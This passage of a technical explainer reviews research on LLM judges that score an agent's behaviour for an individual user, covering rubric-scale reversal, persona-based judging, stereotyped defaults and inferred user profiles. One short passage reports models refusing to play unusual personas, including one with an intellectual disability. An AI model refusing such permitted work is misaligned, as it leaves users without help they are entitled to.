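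Unlike the conventions in these datasets, which are shared by groups of raters, the cook's belong to one household. In her kitchen, a washed pan in the draining rack counts as put away. Everyone who lives there knows this, so she may not think to write it down. If she leaves it out, the judge would mark the second line of her rubric as failed whenever the robot left a pan to dry, and the robot might learn to put pans away wet.

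Adding a second judge probably wouldn't reveal the mistake. When Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors on criteria with graded levels, the three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96 per cent of their verdicts. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Judges from different companies can evidently share a default, so their agreement is weak evidence that they have understood the user.

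A numerical correction is also risky. Rao and Callison-Burch found that moving scores for "engaging" up one level greatly improved agreement with the labels in one collection of conversations but reduced it in another, although the criterion had the same wording in both. They propose giving the judge a sample essay for each level but haven't tried it. The cook's equivalent would be a sample kitchen for each level, including one with a pan in the rack.

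She should also state when the judge may abstain. On two sets of yes-or-no criteria, the judges in this study could answer "cannot assess" but were told to do so rarely, and none ever did. An instruction such as "If the description doesn't say whether the pan is in the rack, answer 'cannot tell'" is clearer than general permission to be unsure.

### What a 5 means

A rubric with levels also relies on the judge to treat each number as a label for its description. If level 1 means "excellent" and level 5 means "poor", an excellent kitchen should get a 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing the numbering and keeping every description the same. They then converted the reversed scores back to the usual direction:

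converted score = lowest level + highest level − reversed score

On a reversed scale from 1 to 5, a score of 1 converts to 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same score after conversion as it gave on the original scale.

Some disagreement is only noise, because a judge can give different scores when it runs twice on the same prompt. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by running the normal rubric a second time:

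effect of reversal = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

The correction reveals a large difference between two judges that look about equally reliable without it. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in both directions 80.8 per cent of the time and gpt-5.4 did so 81.9 per cent of the time. But under the normal rubric, Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for gpt-5.4. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and only about 4 for gpt-5.4.

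Kim and colleagues tested 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of them, and by more than 2 points in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was entirely above zero. The largest effect was 33 points, for Gemma on a scale from 1 to 10. A longer scale leaves more room for small disagreements, so this figure can't be compared with those from five-point scales.

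A reversed scale conflicts with the common convention that higher is better, so this is a deliberately hard test. In an ordinary rubric the convention and the descriptions agree, so the effect on everyday scores may be much smaller. The cook's rubric could be an exception, because her level 5 describes a counter with four objects on it, and a judge that associates a 5 with what people usually consider good may be less likely to give one. Kim and colleagues didn't test descriptions that conflict with ordinary taste.

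Their remedy is to score each outcome in both directions and average the results, which doubles the number of calls. The benefits were small and uneven. In two datasets with human ratings, the correlation with those ratings rose in 13 of 14 combinations, but never by more than 0.04. In three datasets where the judge's scores were used to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, by at most 3.3 points, stayed level in two and fell in two. These comparisons are with a single run, and averaging also breaks ties, which may explain some of the improvement.

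The cook can avoid most of this by using a checklist, where the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and software calculates the score. Kim and colleagues didn't test such verdicts, so they may have their own biases, but there is no numbered scale to misread.

If she prefers levels, she should describe each one by something the judge can check, such as "3: all four items are out, but two have changed places". On the news summaries, reversing the numbers affected six of the seven judges least when they checked a summary's claims against the source text, and most when they rated coherence or relevance, which require an overall impression. The pattern isn't reliable, though, because in another dataset safety was among the worst-affected categories despite fairly explicit criteria. An anchor case for each level would also show whether the judge is using the scale as she intended. If the judge gives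 different levels when she reverses the numbers, the software can treat the result as an abstention.

### Reversing the evidence or the criterion

At a minimum, a judge's verdict should change when the facts change. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without seeing the answer being judged. Its balanced accuracy was between 80 and 88 per cent, which led them to doubt that the judge met this requirement. This accuracy doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are hard and most answers fail them. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, changing one thing at a time.

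Both used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. In the first experiment, the conversation and the criterion stayed the same. A language model called Mistral-7B wrote one answer that was meant to satisfy the criterion and another that was meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed each answer separately:

| Judge's verdicts | Pairs | Share of 493 |
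|---|---|---|
| Correctly passed only the satisfying answer | 186 | 37.7% |
| Passed only the violating answer | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

In total, the judge passed 59 per cent of the satisfying answers and 40 per cent of the violating ones, so its verdicts depended only weakly on the evidence.

In the second experiment, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8 per cent of cases when the answers came from a Gemma model and in 32.2 per cent when they came from a Llama model. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the answer on both the criterion and its opposite. This happened with 82 per cent of the Gemma answers.

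Some of these double failures may be correct. If the original criterion is "recommends the right dose" and the reversed one is "recommends a wrong dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria and the paired answers by hand, but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may have contributed to the failures in the first experiment.

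The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is a more serious limitation. It has only about 7 billion parameters and belongs to an older generation of models, and an equally small model wrote the test material. The paper says the problem isn't due to limited model capacity, but its results can't support that claim because it tested only one judge. A current frontier model might do far better. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, correctly handled all 400 conflict-free cases that Pan and colleagues gave it as full text.

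The results matter for anyone who uses a small judge to save money, which is tempting in a training run with thousands of episodes. They matter particularly for atypical goals, which can reverse an ordinary criterion. For example, most people's rubrics would include "the kettle is in the cupboard", and the cook's includes the opposite. A judge that gives the same verdict under both rubrics can't be following hers.

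She can run both tests in a few minutes. She takes the description of a kitchen that she likes, swaps the salt and the oil, and checks that the verdict on her first line changes from "met" to "not met". Then she restores the description, changes the line to "the four items are not in this order", and checks that the verdict is again "not met". If the judge gets these two cases wrong, she can keep them in the prompt as anchors, but she should then test it on a different swap, since it may only have copied the labels. If it still fails, she needs a stronger judge or, for this line, a simple software check of the order.

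During training, the software can use the same idea to decide when the judge should abstain. It asks the judge about each line and its exact opposite, and counts the verdict only if the two answers differ. This doubles the number of calls and may leave little to train on if the judge is weak. In the second experiment, it would have discarded 83 per cent of the verdicts on the Gemma answers.

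## Describing the user with a persona

The cook could tell the judge who she is instead of writing a rubric. A persona describes the user, for example by her age, job, politics or health. It is quick to write, but the judge has to infer from it what she would want.

### From traits to a preference

The prompt for such a judge contains the persona, the task and two outcomes, and asks which outcome this person would prefer. A trait helps only if it is more common among people who prefer one outcome than among people who prefer the other. In the log-odds form introduced for few-shot examples:

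evidence from a trait = log( share of people preferring A who have the trait / share of people preferring B who have it )

Suppose a user is choosing between kitchen A, with the everyday items out on the counter, and kitchen B, with everything in the cupboards. "Aged 58, retired teacher" probably describes about the same share of the people who prefer A as of those who prefer B. The ratio of those shares is then close to 1, so the evidence is close to 0 and the judge uses its default.

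"Low vision" is more informative. Suppose that only one person in ten wants everyday items kept out on the counter, but three in four people with low vision do. A judge using these rates would move from odds of 9 to 1 against the counter to 3 to 1 in favour. The persona still wouldn't determine the order of the items. A kettle, salt, oil and knife block can stand in 24 different orders, and low vision gives no reason to expect the salt to the left of the oil.

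Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, use the term "persona sparsity" for the problem that a persona's traits may reveal little about the choice being judged. In their example, knowing that someone is a doctor doesn't reveal which drinks he likes.

Uninformative traits can still do harm. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), an assistant had a stored note that the user enjoys a lively home full of people. When the user asked for help with a moody cat, words that had almost no chance of appearing in the reply without the note became much more probable with it. This experiment tested writing, but a judge could also make an unfounded inference from "retired teacher", perhaps that she likes bare, orderly surfaces.

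A persona can therefore change a verdict without making it more accurate. In *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), three models filled in a personality questionnaire after being told to be high or low on a given trait. Their scores moved in the requested direction on all six traits. This shows only that the models could match each trait's name to the answers that go with it. It doesn't establish whether the traits combined as they do in real people.

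### A test on real users

Dong and colleagues ran the first careful test of judges that rely on personas, using four models of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4, which did best on average. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Dataset | What the judge has to predict | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply the user rated higher | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The user's answer to a survey question | 57.5% | 63.5% |
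| Empathetic Conversations | Which of two responses to a news article the user wrote | 49.8% | 59.1% |
| Personal Reddit | Which of two online comments the user wrote | – | 94.6% |

(A caption attributes the comparison with and without a persona to another model, Command R+, but the figures with a persona are GPT-4's.)

The result for Personal Reddit is so high because the task is closer to text matching. The dataset contains comments chosen because they reveal facts about their writers. Someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school, for example, must have been of school age around 1990. The judge only has to pick the comment that fits the age, job or country in the profile. Dong and colleagues themselves doubt that this counts as personalisation. In the cook example, the equivalent would be a persona that already mentioned the kettle on the counter.

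Only PRISM tests the task that a judge of an agent's behaviour has to do, choosing between two outcomes on the user's behalf. Its personas listed nine traits, including age, education, religion and country of birth, and they raised the judge's average accuracy from 68.5 to 72.8 per cent. With a persona, the judge could still have been right on as few as 14 per cent of the default-opposed pairs, which are the ones it got wrong without a persona.

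Even the 4 points may have little to do with the users. Dong and colleagues also ran GPT-4 with religion as the only trait, and their published counts give an accuracy of 72.7 per cent, the same as with all nine traits. If the other eight traits had helped the judge much in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, removing them should have lowered its accuracy.

On OpinionQA, the traits did matter. Accuracy was about 59 per cent with religion alone and 63 per cent with the full persona, which included the respondent's party and ideology. Many of the survey's questions concern public affairs, where party is a good clue to a person's answers, but few traits are as good a clue to which kitchen layout a person would prefer.

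### Verdicts only when the judge is certain

To address sparse personas, Dong and colleagues asked the judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and treated ratings above 80 as certain. On PRISM, GPT-4 was certain about only 12 per cent of pairs (120 of 991), but its accuracy on those rose to 90 per cent (108 of 120). On OpinionQA, it was certain in 16 per cent of cases and right in 80 per cent of those. On Empathetic Conversations, it was certain in only 4 of 506 cases.

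The remedy also requires the judge's stated certainty to track its accuracy. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it labelled its answers certain. Llama 3 70B labelled its answers certain on about three-quarters of the PRISM pairs and was right on 75 per cent of those, barely above its average.

The test with religion alone suggests that the 12 per cent of cases where the judge doesn't abstain include few where the user and the default disagree. If they included those cases, abstaining on the other 88 per cent might be acceptable. Given only the user's religion, GPT-4 still gave ratings of certainty on 92 PRISM pairs and was right on 88 per cent of them. The prompt defined a rating above 80 to mean that the user's profile gave "direct and explicit evidence" for the choice, which a person's religion can hardly have done so often. Dong and colleagues explain that one reply was often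 so much better that the preferred choice was obvious whatever the persona, and in those cases the judge was certain because of its default.

For the cook, such a judge would be certain about spilled milk and, at best, unsure about the kettle. If the judge were confident in a wrong default, that default would pass the threshold, and the questions in Blair and colleagues' dialogue could also miss it.

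The judge's certainty depended more on the persona on OpinionQA. When Dong and colleagues cut the persona to religion alone, the number of cases in which the judge was certain fell from 480 to 10. A user can run the same check by deleting most of her persona. If the judge stays just as certain, its certainty doesn't come from what she wrote.

### People and newer judges given the same personas

A weak result could mean that GPT-4 used the personas badly or that the personas contained too little information. To find out which, Dong and colleagues showed people recruited online the same personas for 300 of the OpinionQA cases and asked them to predict the respondents' answers. The majority vote of three people was right in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-4 and an average of 59.6 per cent for individual annotators.

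This suggests that the persona is the bottleneck and that a more capable judge wouldn't gain much from the same few traits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people and language models may misjudge a group in the same way. A statistical model fitted to thousands of other respondents would give a better estimate of how much the traits can predict, but Dong and colleagues didn't include one.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It tested Dong and colleagues' prompt on PRISM with three Llama 3 models, after removing the pairs on which language-model judges largely agreed. With demographic details, accuracy rose from 51.7 to 55.0 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 52.8 to 54.1 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, but fell from 54.4 to 53.9 per cent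 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so only the smallest model clearly benefited.

The models differ from those in the first test, but the fall from 73 to about 54 per cent suggests that much of the earlier accuracy came from pairs with an obvious answer. The filter also made the test easier in one respect, because judges that disagree with one another have no strong shared default to overcome. A little information about the user should then be enough to change the verdict, but demographic details seldom provided even that much. The filter removed any pair on which all the judges confidently opposed the user, so the test doesn't show how well a persona works against a strong default.

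Trained reward models seem to respond even less. In *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), steering several of them with prompts describing 180 demographic groups had almost no statistically significant effect, perhaps because such models get little training with information about the reader.

A more recent judge, gpt-oss-120b, also continued to apply its general standards. Spohn and colleagues had it rate how personalised the responses of two models were, although neither model had any information about the user. The larger model scored 16 to 30 per cent higher than the smaller one, evidently because it wrote better. Giving the judge a persona to compare the responses with reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Persona descriptions are also sparse, which is one reason He and colleagues used examples instead.

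### People who don't fit their group

Even an informative trait describes a group, and the user may differ from most of its members. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023), Li, Peris and colleagues sorted more than 18,000 survey participants by their answers instead of their traits. Each of the six clusters contained a mix of demographic groups, and people from the same group ended up in different clusters.

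Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied "incongruous personas", in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In the survey data they analysed, 44.5 per cent of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

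They gave seven language models personas that stated an opinion outright, with or without a demographic group, and asked for statements that this person would agree with. GPT-4 then checked which side each statement supported. The table shows the share of statements that supported the persona's stated opinion:

| Subject | Opinion only | Opinion plus a group that tends to hold it | Opinion plus a group that tends not to |
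|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models were 9.7 points less steerable towards the incongruous personas. GPT-3.5, the most steerable of the seven, was hardly affected on race and gender, but its steerability on politics dropped from 100 to 83.5 per cent. The experiment measured the text the models generated, not how they judge outcomes, and most of the models belonged to the Llama 2 family, which is now old.

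The first column matters most for an atypical user. Adding a group that fits the opinion made almost no difference, while adding one that doesn't fit lowered scores by 6 to 16 points. The models already had the opinion in plain words, so adding the group could only make the results worse. If judges behave similarly, a user whose wish is unusual for someone like her would do better to state the wish and leave out the description.

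*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that some models refused to play unusual personas that they treated as contradictory, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. One model also sometimes refused to write an introduction for a persona with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. If a judge refused in this way because of the cook's low vision, her robot would get no reward at all.

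#### Training a model to keep the unusual traits

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve the problem through training. Its method, QuirkyMind, gives the model the persona and the question in two forms, or streams. One is the ordinary text, which keeps the exact wording. For the other, a small network converts a list of numbers summarising the meaning into 32 "soft tokens", which are learned inputs used in place of words.

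Training then works through a series of questions that the person has already answered, alternating between two goals. The first is to bring the model's internal representation of the person closer to the answer this person gave than to the other options:

penalty = −log [ exp(s(true answer)) / Σ exp(s(option)) ]

Here s measures the similarity between the representation and an answer, and the sum covers all the options. The penalty is small only if the true answer is closest to the representation, even when most of the person's group would have chosen another. The second goal is to adjust the soft tokens to make the model more likely to write the true answer. A last stage trains a small add-on for the task and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged.

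Chu and colleagues tested the method on US survey data about seven topics, with separate groups of respondents for training and testing. They classified about 61 per cent of the cases as incongruous because the respondent's view departed from the group's usual one. The table compares accuracy with the persona alone and with the full method:

| Base model | Typical respondents | Incongruous respondents |
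|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% → 35.4% | 28.4% → 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% → 39.8% | 27.8% → 36.5% |
| Mistral 8B | 28.5% → 40.6% | 26.8% → 38.2% |

The method helped incongruous respondents, but it helped typical ones more with all three models, so it widened the gap it was meant to close. The full method also had access to the person's earlier answers, which the persona-only version lacked, so some of the improvement may come from those answers rather than from better use of the persona.

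The Llama results are also inconsistent, because Chu and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 40.7 per cent but no more than 35.4 per cent for either group of respondents. On a second dataset, QuirkyMind scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on a measure of exaggerated stereotypes (0.862 against 0.725), which weakens their claim that it avoids caricature. Like the other work on incongruous personas, these experiments didn't involve judging. The models predicted survey answers and were still wrong about 60 per cent of the time or more.

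### When the group's stereotype becomes the new default

Suppose the cook has a neighbour who also has low vision but wants his counter bare because he knocks things over. Without a persona, the judge favours a bare counter, which suits him but not her. If adding "low vision" leads the judge to favour keeping things within reach, its judgments match what she wants, apart from the order, but no longer match what he wants. The persona has replaced the default for people in general with a default for people with low vision, and the neighbour's goal is atypical for that group.

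If three in four people with low vision want what the cook wants, this exchange raises the judge's accuracy for the group from 25 to 75 per cent. But the neighbour would have been better off telling the judge nothing.

The judge's assumptions about the group can also be wrong, as in the earlier example where it treated low vision as a reason to clear the counter. Even good average performance across people with low vision wouldn't prove that the judge had represented any one of them accurately.

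Adding more detail to a persona may weaken a stereotype without stopping a model from guessing about the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 language models made unsupported inferences about users. The rate was 44.8 per cent for personas that matched common stereotypes and 37.0 per cent for personas that contradicted them. Inferences based on stereotypes fell from 12.7 to 7.6 per cent, but other unsupported inferences fell only from 32.1 to 29.4 per cent. The study examined profiles that models wrote about users, and the effect on a judge's verdicts might be smaller or larger.

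A user can test whether the judge is relying on a stereotype by changing one trait and rerunning the same pairs. If replacing "low vision" with "good eyesight" reverses the verdict on the kettle, the judge is using a belief about the group. The user can keep the trait if that belief is true of her. The neighbour should replace the trait with "keep the counter clear, because I knock things over".

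## Inferring a written profile from the user's past choices

The cook and her neighbour both have low vision, so the judge can't infer from that trait which of them wants the kettle on the counter, but it could from their past choices. If the cook takes the kettle back out of the cupboard after the robot puts it away, software can record a preference pair, with her arrangement as preferred and the robot's as rejected. She doesn't have to label anything, and as long as the robot follows the judge's default, most of her corrections will be default-opposed pairs.

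The judge could use this record directly, as few-shot examples. Alternatively, one language model could read the record and write a short description of what the person seems to want, and a second model could predict her new choices from that description. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) has a prompt for each step. The first contains past choices, each with the question and the chosen and rejected answers, and an instruction to summarize the person's preferences concisely. The second contains the summary, two new answers, and a question about which one the person would prefer.

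How much a written profile helps the judge depends on what it contains. "She finds things by reaching, so everyday items need fixed places" would help the judge assess kitchens that aren't among the user's past choices. "She likes an organised kitchen" would be just as true, but a judge without the profile already favours organised kitchens.

### How much a profile tells the judge

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of information about a person: demographic traits, past ratings, and a value profile, which is a short text stating what the person values. They used six datasets, covering American political opinions (OpinionQA), hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations (DICES), moral judgments (ValuePrism), British political opinions, and choices between chatbot replies (PRISM).

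A prompted model called the encoder read some of a person's ratings and listed values or beliefs that might explain them. A second model, the decoder, then predicted the person's other ratings from this list. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder, Gemma 2 9B, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They trained a separate decoder for each kind of information about the person, plus one that received none, and repeated the process with five random splits. The decoder therefore doesn't need to be trained on a new user's ratings, but the method does need ratings from many other people.

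The comparison uses the decoder's loss on ratings it hasn't seen:

loss = average of −log P(the person's actual answer)

usable information = loss without information about the person − loss with it

Suppose the cook judges two pairs of kitchens. The kitchens in the first pair differ in spilled milk, and the decoder gives her choice a probability of 0.9 with or without a profile. The kitchens in the second pair differ in where the kettle stands, and the profile raises the probability of her choice from 0.2 to 0.6. The average loss over both pairs falls from 0.86 to 0.31, so the profile provides 0.55 units of usable information, all from the second pair. If the profile had raised that probability only to 0.4, it would still have provided 0.35 units, although the decoder would still have picked the wrong kitchen.

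The decoder without personal information has trained on the same task, so the other decoders can't beat it just by learning the answer format.

The table gives the usable information in the four larger datasets. The past ratings number up to 32 per person, or 16 in DICES. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles.

| Dataset | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings | Profile as share of past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
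| OpinionQA | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hate speech | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

Past ratings were the most informative in all four datasets. Profiles came second and demographics a distant third, except on OpinionQA, where demographics were slightly more informative than profiles. Political ideology alone provided 0.091 units there. Profiles and demographics together were as informative as the 32 past ratings.

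Sorensen and colleagues conclude that profiles keep more than 70 per cent of the usable information in a person's ratings, but two of their four figures, those for ValuePrism and DICES, need qualification. Each "rater" in ValuePrism represents a single value, right or duty rather than a person, and a short text can easily capture that. In DICES, each person gave about 400 ratings. The encoder received every rating set aside for it, while the decoder that worked from ratings received at most 16, so the profile may be based on far more evidence than the ratings it is compared with.

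The results on PRISM, the only dataset of choices between two outcomes, are too noisy to rank the methods, since profiles there seem to keep 220 per cent of the information in the ratings.

The gains in accuracy were moderate. On OpinionQA, a profile raised it from 52.0 to 60.3 per cent. This implies only that the profile corrected at least 17 per cent of the answers that the decoder got wrong without personal information. For the other three large datasets, the minimum is between 14 and 44 per cent.

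The quality of the profile also depends on the model that writes it. On hate speech, profiles written by a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model kept 18 per cent of the information, compared with 76 per cent for Gemini's. On DICES, predictions were worse with profiles from either of the two Gemma models than with no information.

### Past choices pasted in directly

A profile helped about as much as eight past ratings on OpinionQA, and as much as four to eight on hate speech and DICES. A user with only a handful of labelled cases might therefore do as well putting them straight into the prompt as inferring a profile from them. On OpinionQA, more ratings kept helping up to the maximum of 32, whereas the prompted judges in earlier tests mostly stopped improving after three to five examples, probably because this decoder had been trained to use ratings.

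Other studies found that summaries work better than raw history. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) predicted whether an argument would persuade a particular person, using either a written profile or the person's latest 10, 50, 100 or 500 records. Predictions from the raw records were substantially worse at every length, and adding more records made them worse still. Ma and colleagues' judges also did worse with a user's old posts than with criteria inferred from those posts.

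The results are compatible because the histories differ. The past ratings in Sorensen and colleagues' datasets are answers to the same kind of question as the new ones, while an old post may have nothing to do with the current choice. The cook could use her corrections to the counter directly because they resemble the ratings, but a year of everything she has said to the robot would need summarising first.

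*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to overestimate what a profile has captured. The system uses 14 language-model "experts", each summarising a person's World Values Survey answers on one topic, such as religion or migration. A model given the combined profile reproduced 90.8 per cent of the person's answers, where an answer counted as correct if it fell in the right range of the scale. But the profile had been written from those same answers. When Wang and colleagues removed one topic from the profile and asked about that topic, accuracy dropped to 57.4 per cent.

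This was still better than the 52.1 per cent from restating each answer as a sentence. Pasting in the raw questions and answers gave 53.0 per cent, but on only 60 of the 480 people, so that comparison is weaker. Accuracy tended to be lower on topics where people disagreed more, which are the topics where a judge most needs to know about the individual.

### Sharing a profile with other people

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with two, four or eight shared ones. They took 100 profiles at random and calculated how well each predicted every training rater's answers. They then used software to search for the set with the lowest total loss when each rater was matched to the best-fitting profile in it. A new person gets whichever shared profile best predicts her past ratings.

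On DICES, eight shared profiles kept 93 per cent of the usable information, while individual profiles kept 71 per cent. When there were only two shared profiles, one described people with a high tolerance for offensive language and the other described people who react strongly to hostility. Eight shared profiles also did about as well as individual ones on OpinionQA. They kept much less than individual profiles on the other two datasets, with 46 per cent against 76 on hate speech and 23 against 94 on ValuePrism. Shared profiles work when people disagree in a few common ways, and they reveal less about each person.

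An unusual person has little influence on which profiles the search keeps, because it minimizes the total loss over everyone. Suppose the two shared profiles for kitchens are "keeps every surface clear" and "relaxed about mess". The first correctly predicts the cook's choice in the 75 pairs where she agrees with the default, but fails in the 25 about the kettle and the other items. The second gets those 25 right but fails whenever there is milk on the floor. The software would probably assign her the first profile, so even after 100 labels the judge would still use its default for her.

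Her loss under that profile would at least give a warning. Sorensen and colleagues suggest using a high loss to find people whom the available profiles describe badly, though it can also indicate careless ratings. Looking at the individual errors would help to tell these causes apart, because the cook's would nearly all concern the same four objects, while a careless rater's would be scattered.

### SynthesizeMe

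Like a single few-shot example, a single past choice usually fits several explanations. SynthesizeMe, the method that Ryan and colleagues developed, generates possible explanations and tests them against the user's other choices. It first sets some of those choices aside for checking and then works in three steps:

1. A language model looks at past pairs without being told which outcome the user chose. It explains which one she might prefer and why, then makes a prediction. The software discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions. It does this ten times with different random subsets and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the choices it set aside.
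2. The model turns the surviving explanations and their pairs into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the software repeats the first step to find the past choices that work best as few-shot examples.

The judge's final prompt contains the persona and the selected examples. Ryan and colleagues tested it on 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 723 participants in PRISM with at least five preference pairs each, again leaving out pairs on which language-model judges largely agreed. These are the results for the largest judge, Llama 3.3 70B:

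| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Running list of facts from past conversations | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The margins of error are about 4 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. With this judge, the whole gain comes from the examples and none from the persona. The 4.4-point improvement in the paper's abstract is over the running list of facts, and the improvement over no information is 5.3 points. Personas helped the 8-billion-parameter judge more when the prompt for writing them had been refined with the 70-billion-parameter model. On Chatbot Arena, such a persona raised that judge's accuracy from 53.7 to 59.2 per cent without any examples.

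The method needs only a few of the user's past choices. On Chatbot Arena, five were enough to beat the judge without personal information, and each further choice, up to 15, added about 0.8 points. But an ordinary reward model that Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned on general data from the same two sources scored higher still, at 71.5 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 63.5 on PRISM. On average, knowing what these users tend to like helped more than knowing about one of them, though this may not hold for someone whose tastes differ from theirs.

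The first step of SynthesizeMe could also work against an atypical user. The model has no information about her yet, so it predicts from its default, and the software discards the pairs the model gets wrong, which are the default-opposed ones. If the model gives the cook's choice about the kettle a 10 per cent chance, that pair will survive about one attempt in ten, while nearly all the spilled-milk pairs will survive. The persona would then describe someone who likes clean floors. Ryan and colleagues' filtered pairs wouldn't reveal this problem. Telling the model which kitchen the cook chose and asking it to explain why would keep the kettle pairs, and the check against her other choices could still catch some bad explanations.

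Many inferred personas are also generic. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched such a statement. For personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model, it found a strong match 56 per cent of the time when the persona and statement belonged to the same person, and about 46 per cent of the time when they belonged to different people. A sample profile in *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a user who values clarity, factual accuracy and correct grammar, as most people do. Persona sparsity can therefore affect even profiles inferred from the user's own choices.

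### Preferences that don't apply

An accurate profile can also mislead the judge. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. An assistant that applies the stored preference will recommend the wrong music.

The benchmark in that work pairs a preference with a request, and the model has to classify whether the preference should determine the response, contribute to it, or play no part. The prompt told the models to consider whether the preference applied. When the right answer was to ignore it, people were correct 86 per cent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 per cent, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent. With several preferences at once, people classified all of them correctly in 73 per cent of cases, and no model did so in more than 6 per cent. The paper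 concludes that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, had the lowest score.

These models come from 2025 or earlier and were interpreting requests, not judging outcomes, but a judge could make the same mistake. Suppose a painter is coming to do the kitchen wall and the cook wants the counter empty for the day. A judge whose profile says that four items must stay out would penalise the robot for clearing them. This time the cook agrees with the default, so the mistake would lower the judge's accuracy on the agreed pairs. *OP-Bench* (2026) points out that tests which only reward the use of stored information can hide such errors.

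*PairPref* (2026) tests for them by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. The cook can do this with two kitchens, one with the items out and one with them put away. The judge should prefer the first on an ordinary evening and the second before the painter arrives.

The work on personalised memory also proposes a remedy, RP-Reasoner, which considers several things the user might mean and ranks them using Bayes' rule:

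P(intention | request, preferences) ∝ P(request | intention, preferences) × P(intention | preferences)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the user would word her request this way if she had that intention. Someone who wanted energetic music would be unlikely to ask for help falling asleep. On the benchmark's harder cases, this approach raised the share in which every preference was handled correctly from about 1 to 24 per cent. A household robot often has no new request to interpret, so the cook may do better to put the condition in the profile: "the four items stay out unless someone needs the counter clear".

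### Reading and correcting the profile

She can add that condition only because the profile is in words, and adding it is useful only if the judge's predictions follow the text. To test whether they do, Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted answers and asked it to match them. It was right between 80 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. The test used the profiles whose predictions differed most, so subtler edits might have less predictable effects. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles but didn't test it.

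ValuePrism gives some idea of how much a correction could help, because the true value behind each set of ratings is known. A decoder gained 0.358 units of usable information from the true value, compared with 0.286 from the inferred profile and 0.305 from 32 past ratings. An accurate statement of the value was more informative than 32 past ratings, at least for "raters" who each stand for one value.

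A user may find much to correct in the profile, because the encoder's prompt permits speculation and different values can explain the same choices. From the cook's record, a model might infer that she likes to display her kitchenware, that bending down hurts her, or that she finds things by touch. All three explain the kettle on the counter, but they lead to different verdicts on a new set of decorative jars. She can correct the profile by deleting the first two. She may also want to delete the third, because it could reveal the low vision she had kept out of her rubric.

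Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. The encoder is prompted for general beliefs instead of ones specific to the question, so "salt between the kettle and the oil" could become "values order and accessibility". In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, details can be lost for a different reason, because the summarising model is instructed to remove conflicting parts when it updates an old summary. The cook wants clear surfaces but also wants four objects left on them, which can look like a conflict. If the model resolves it in favour of the more frequent pattern, it will delete her exception.

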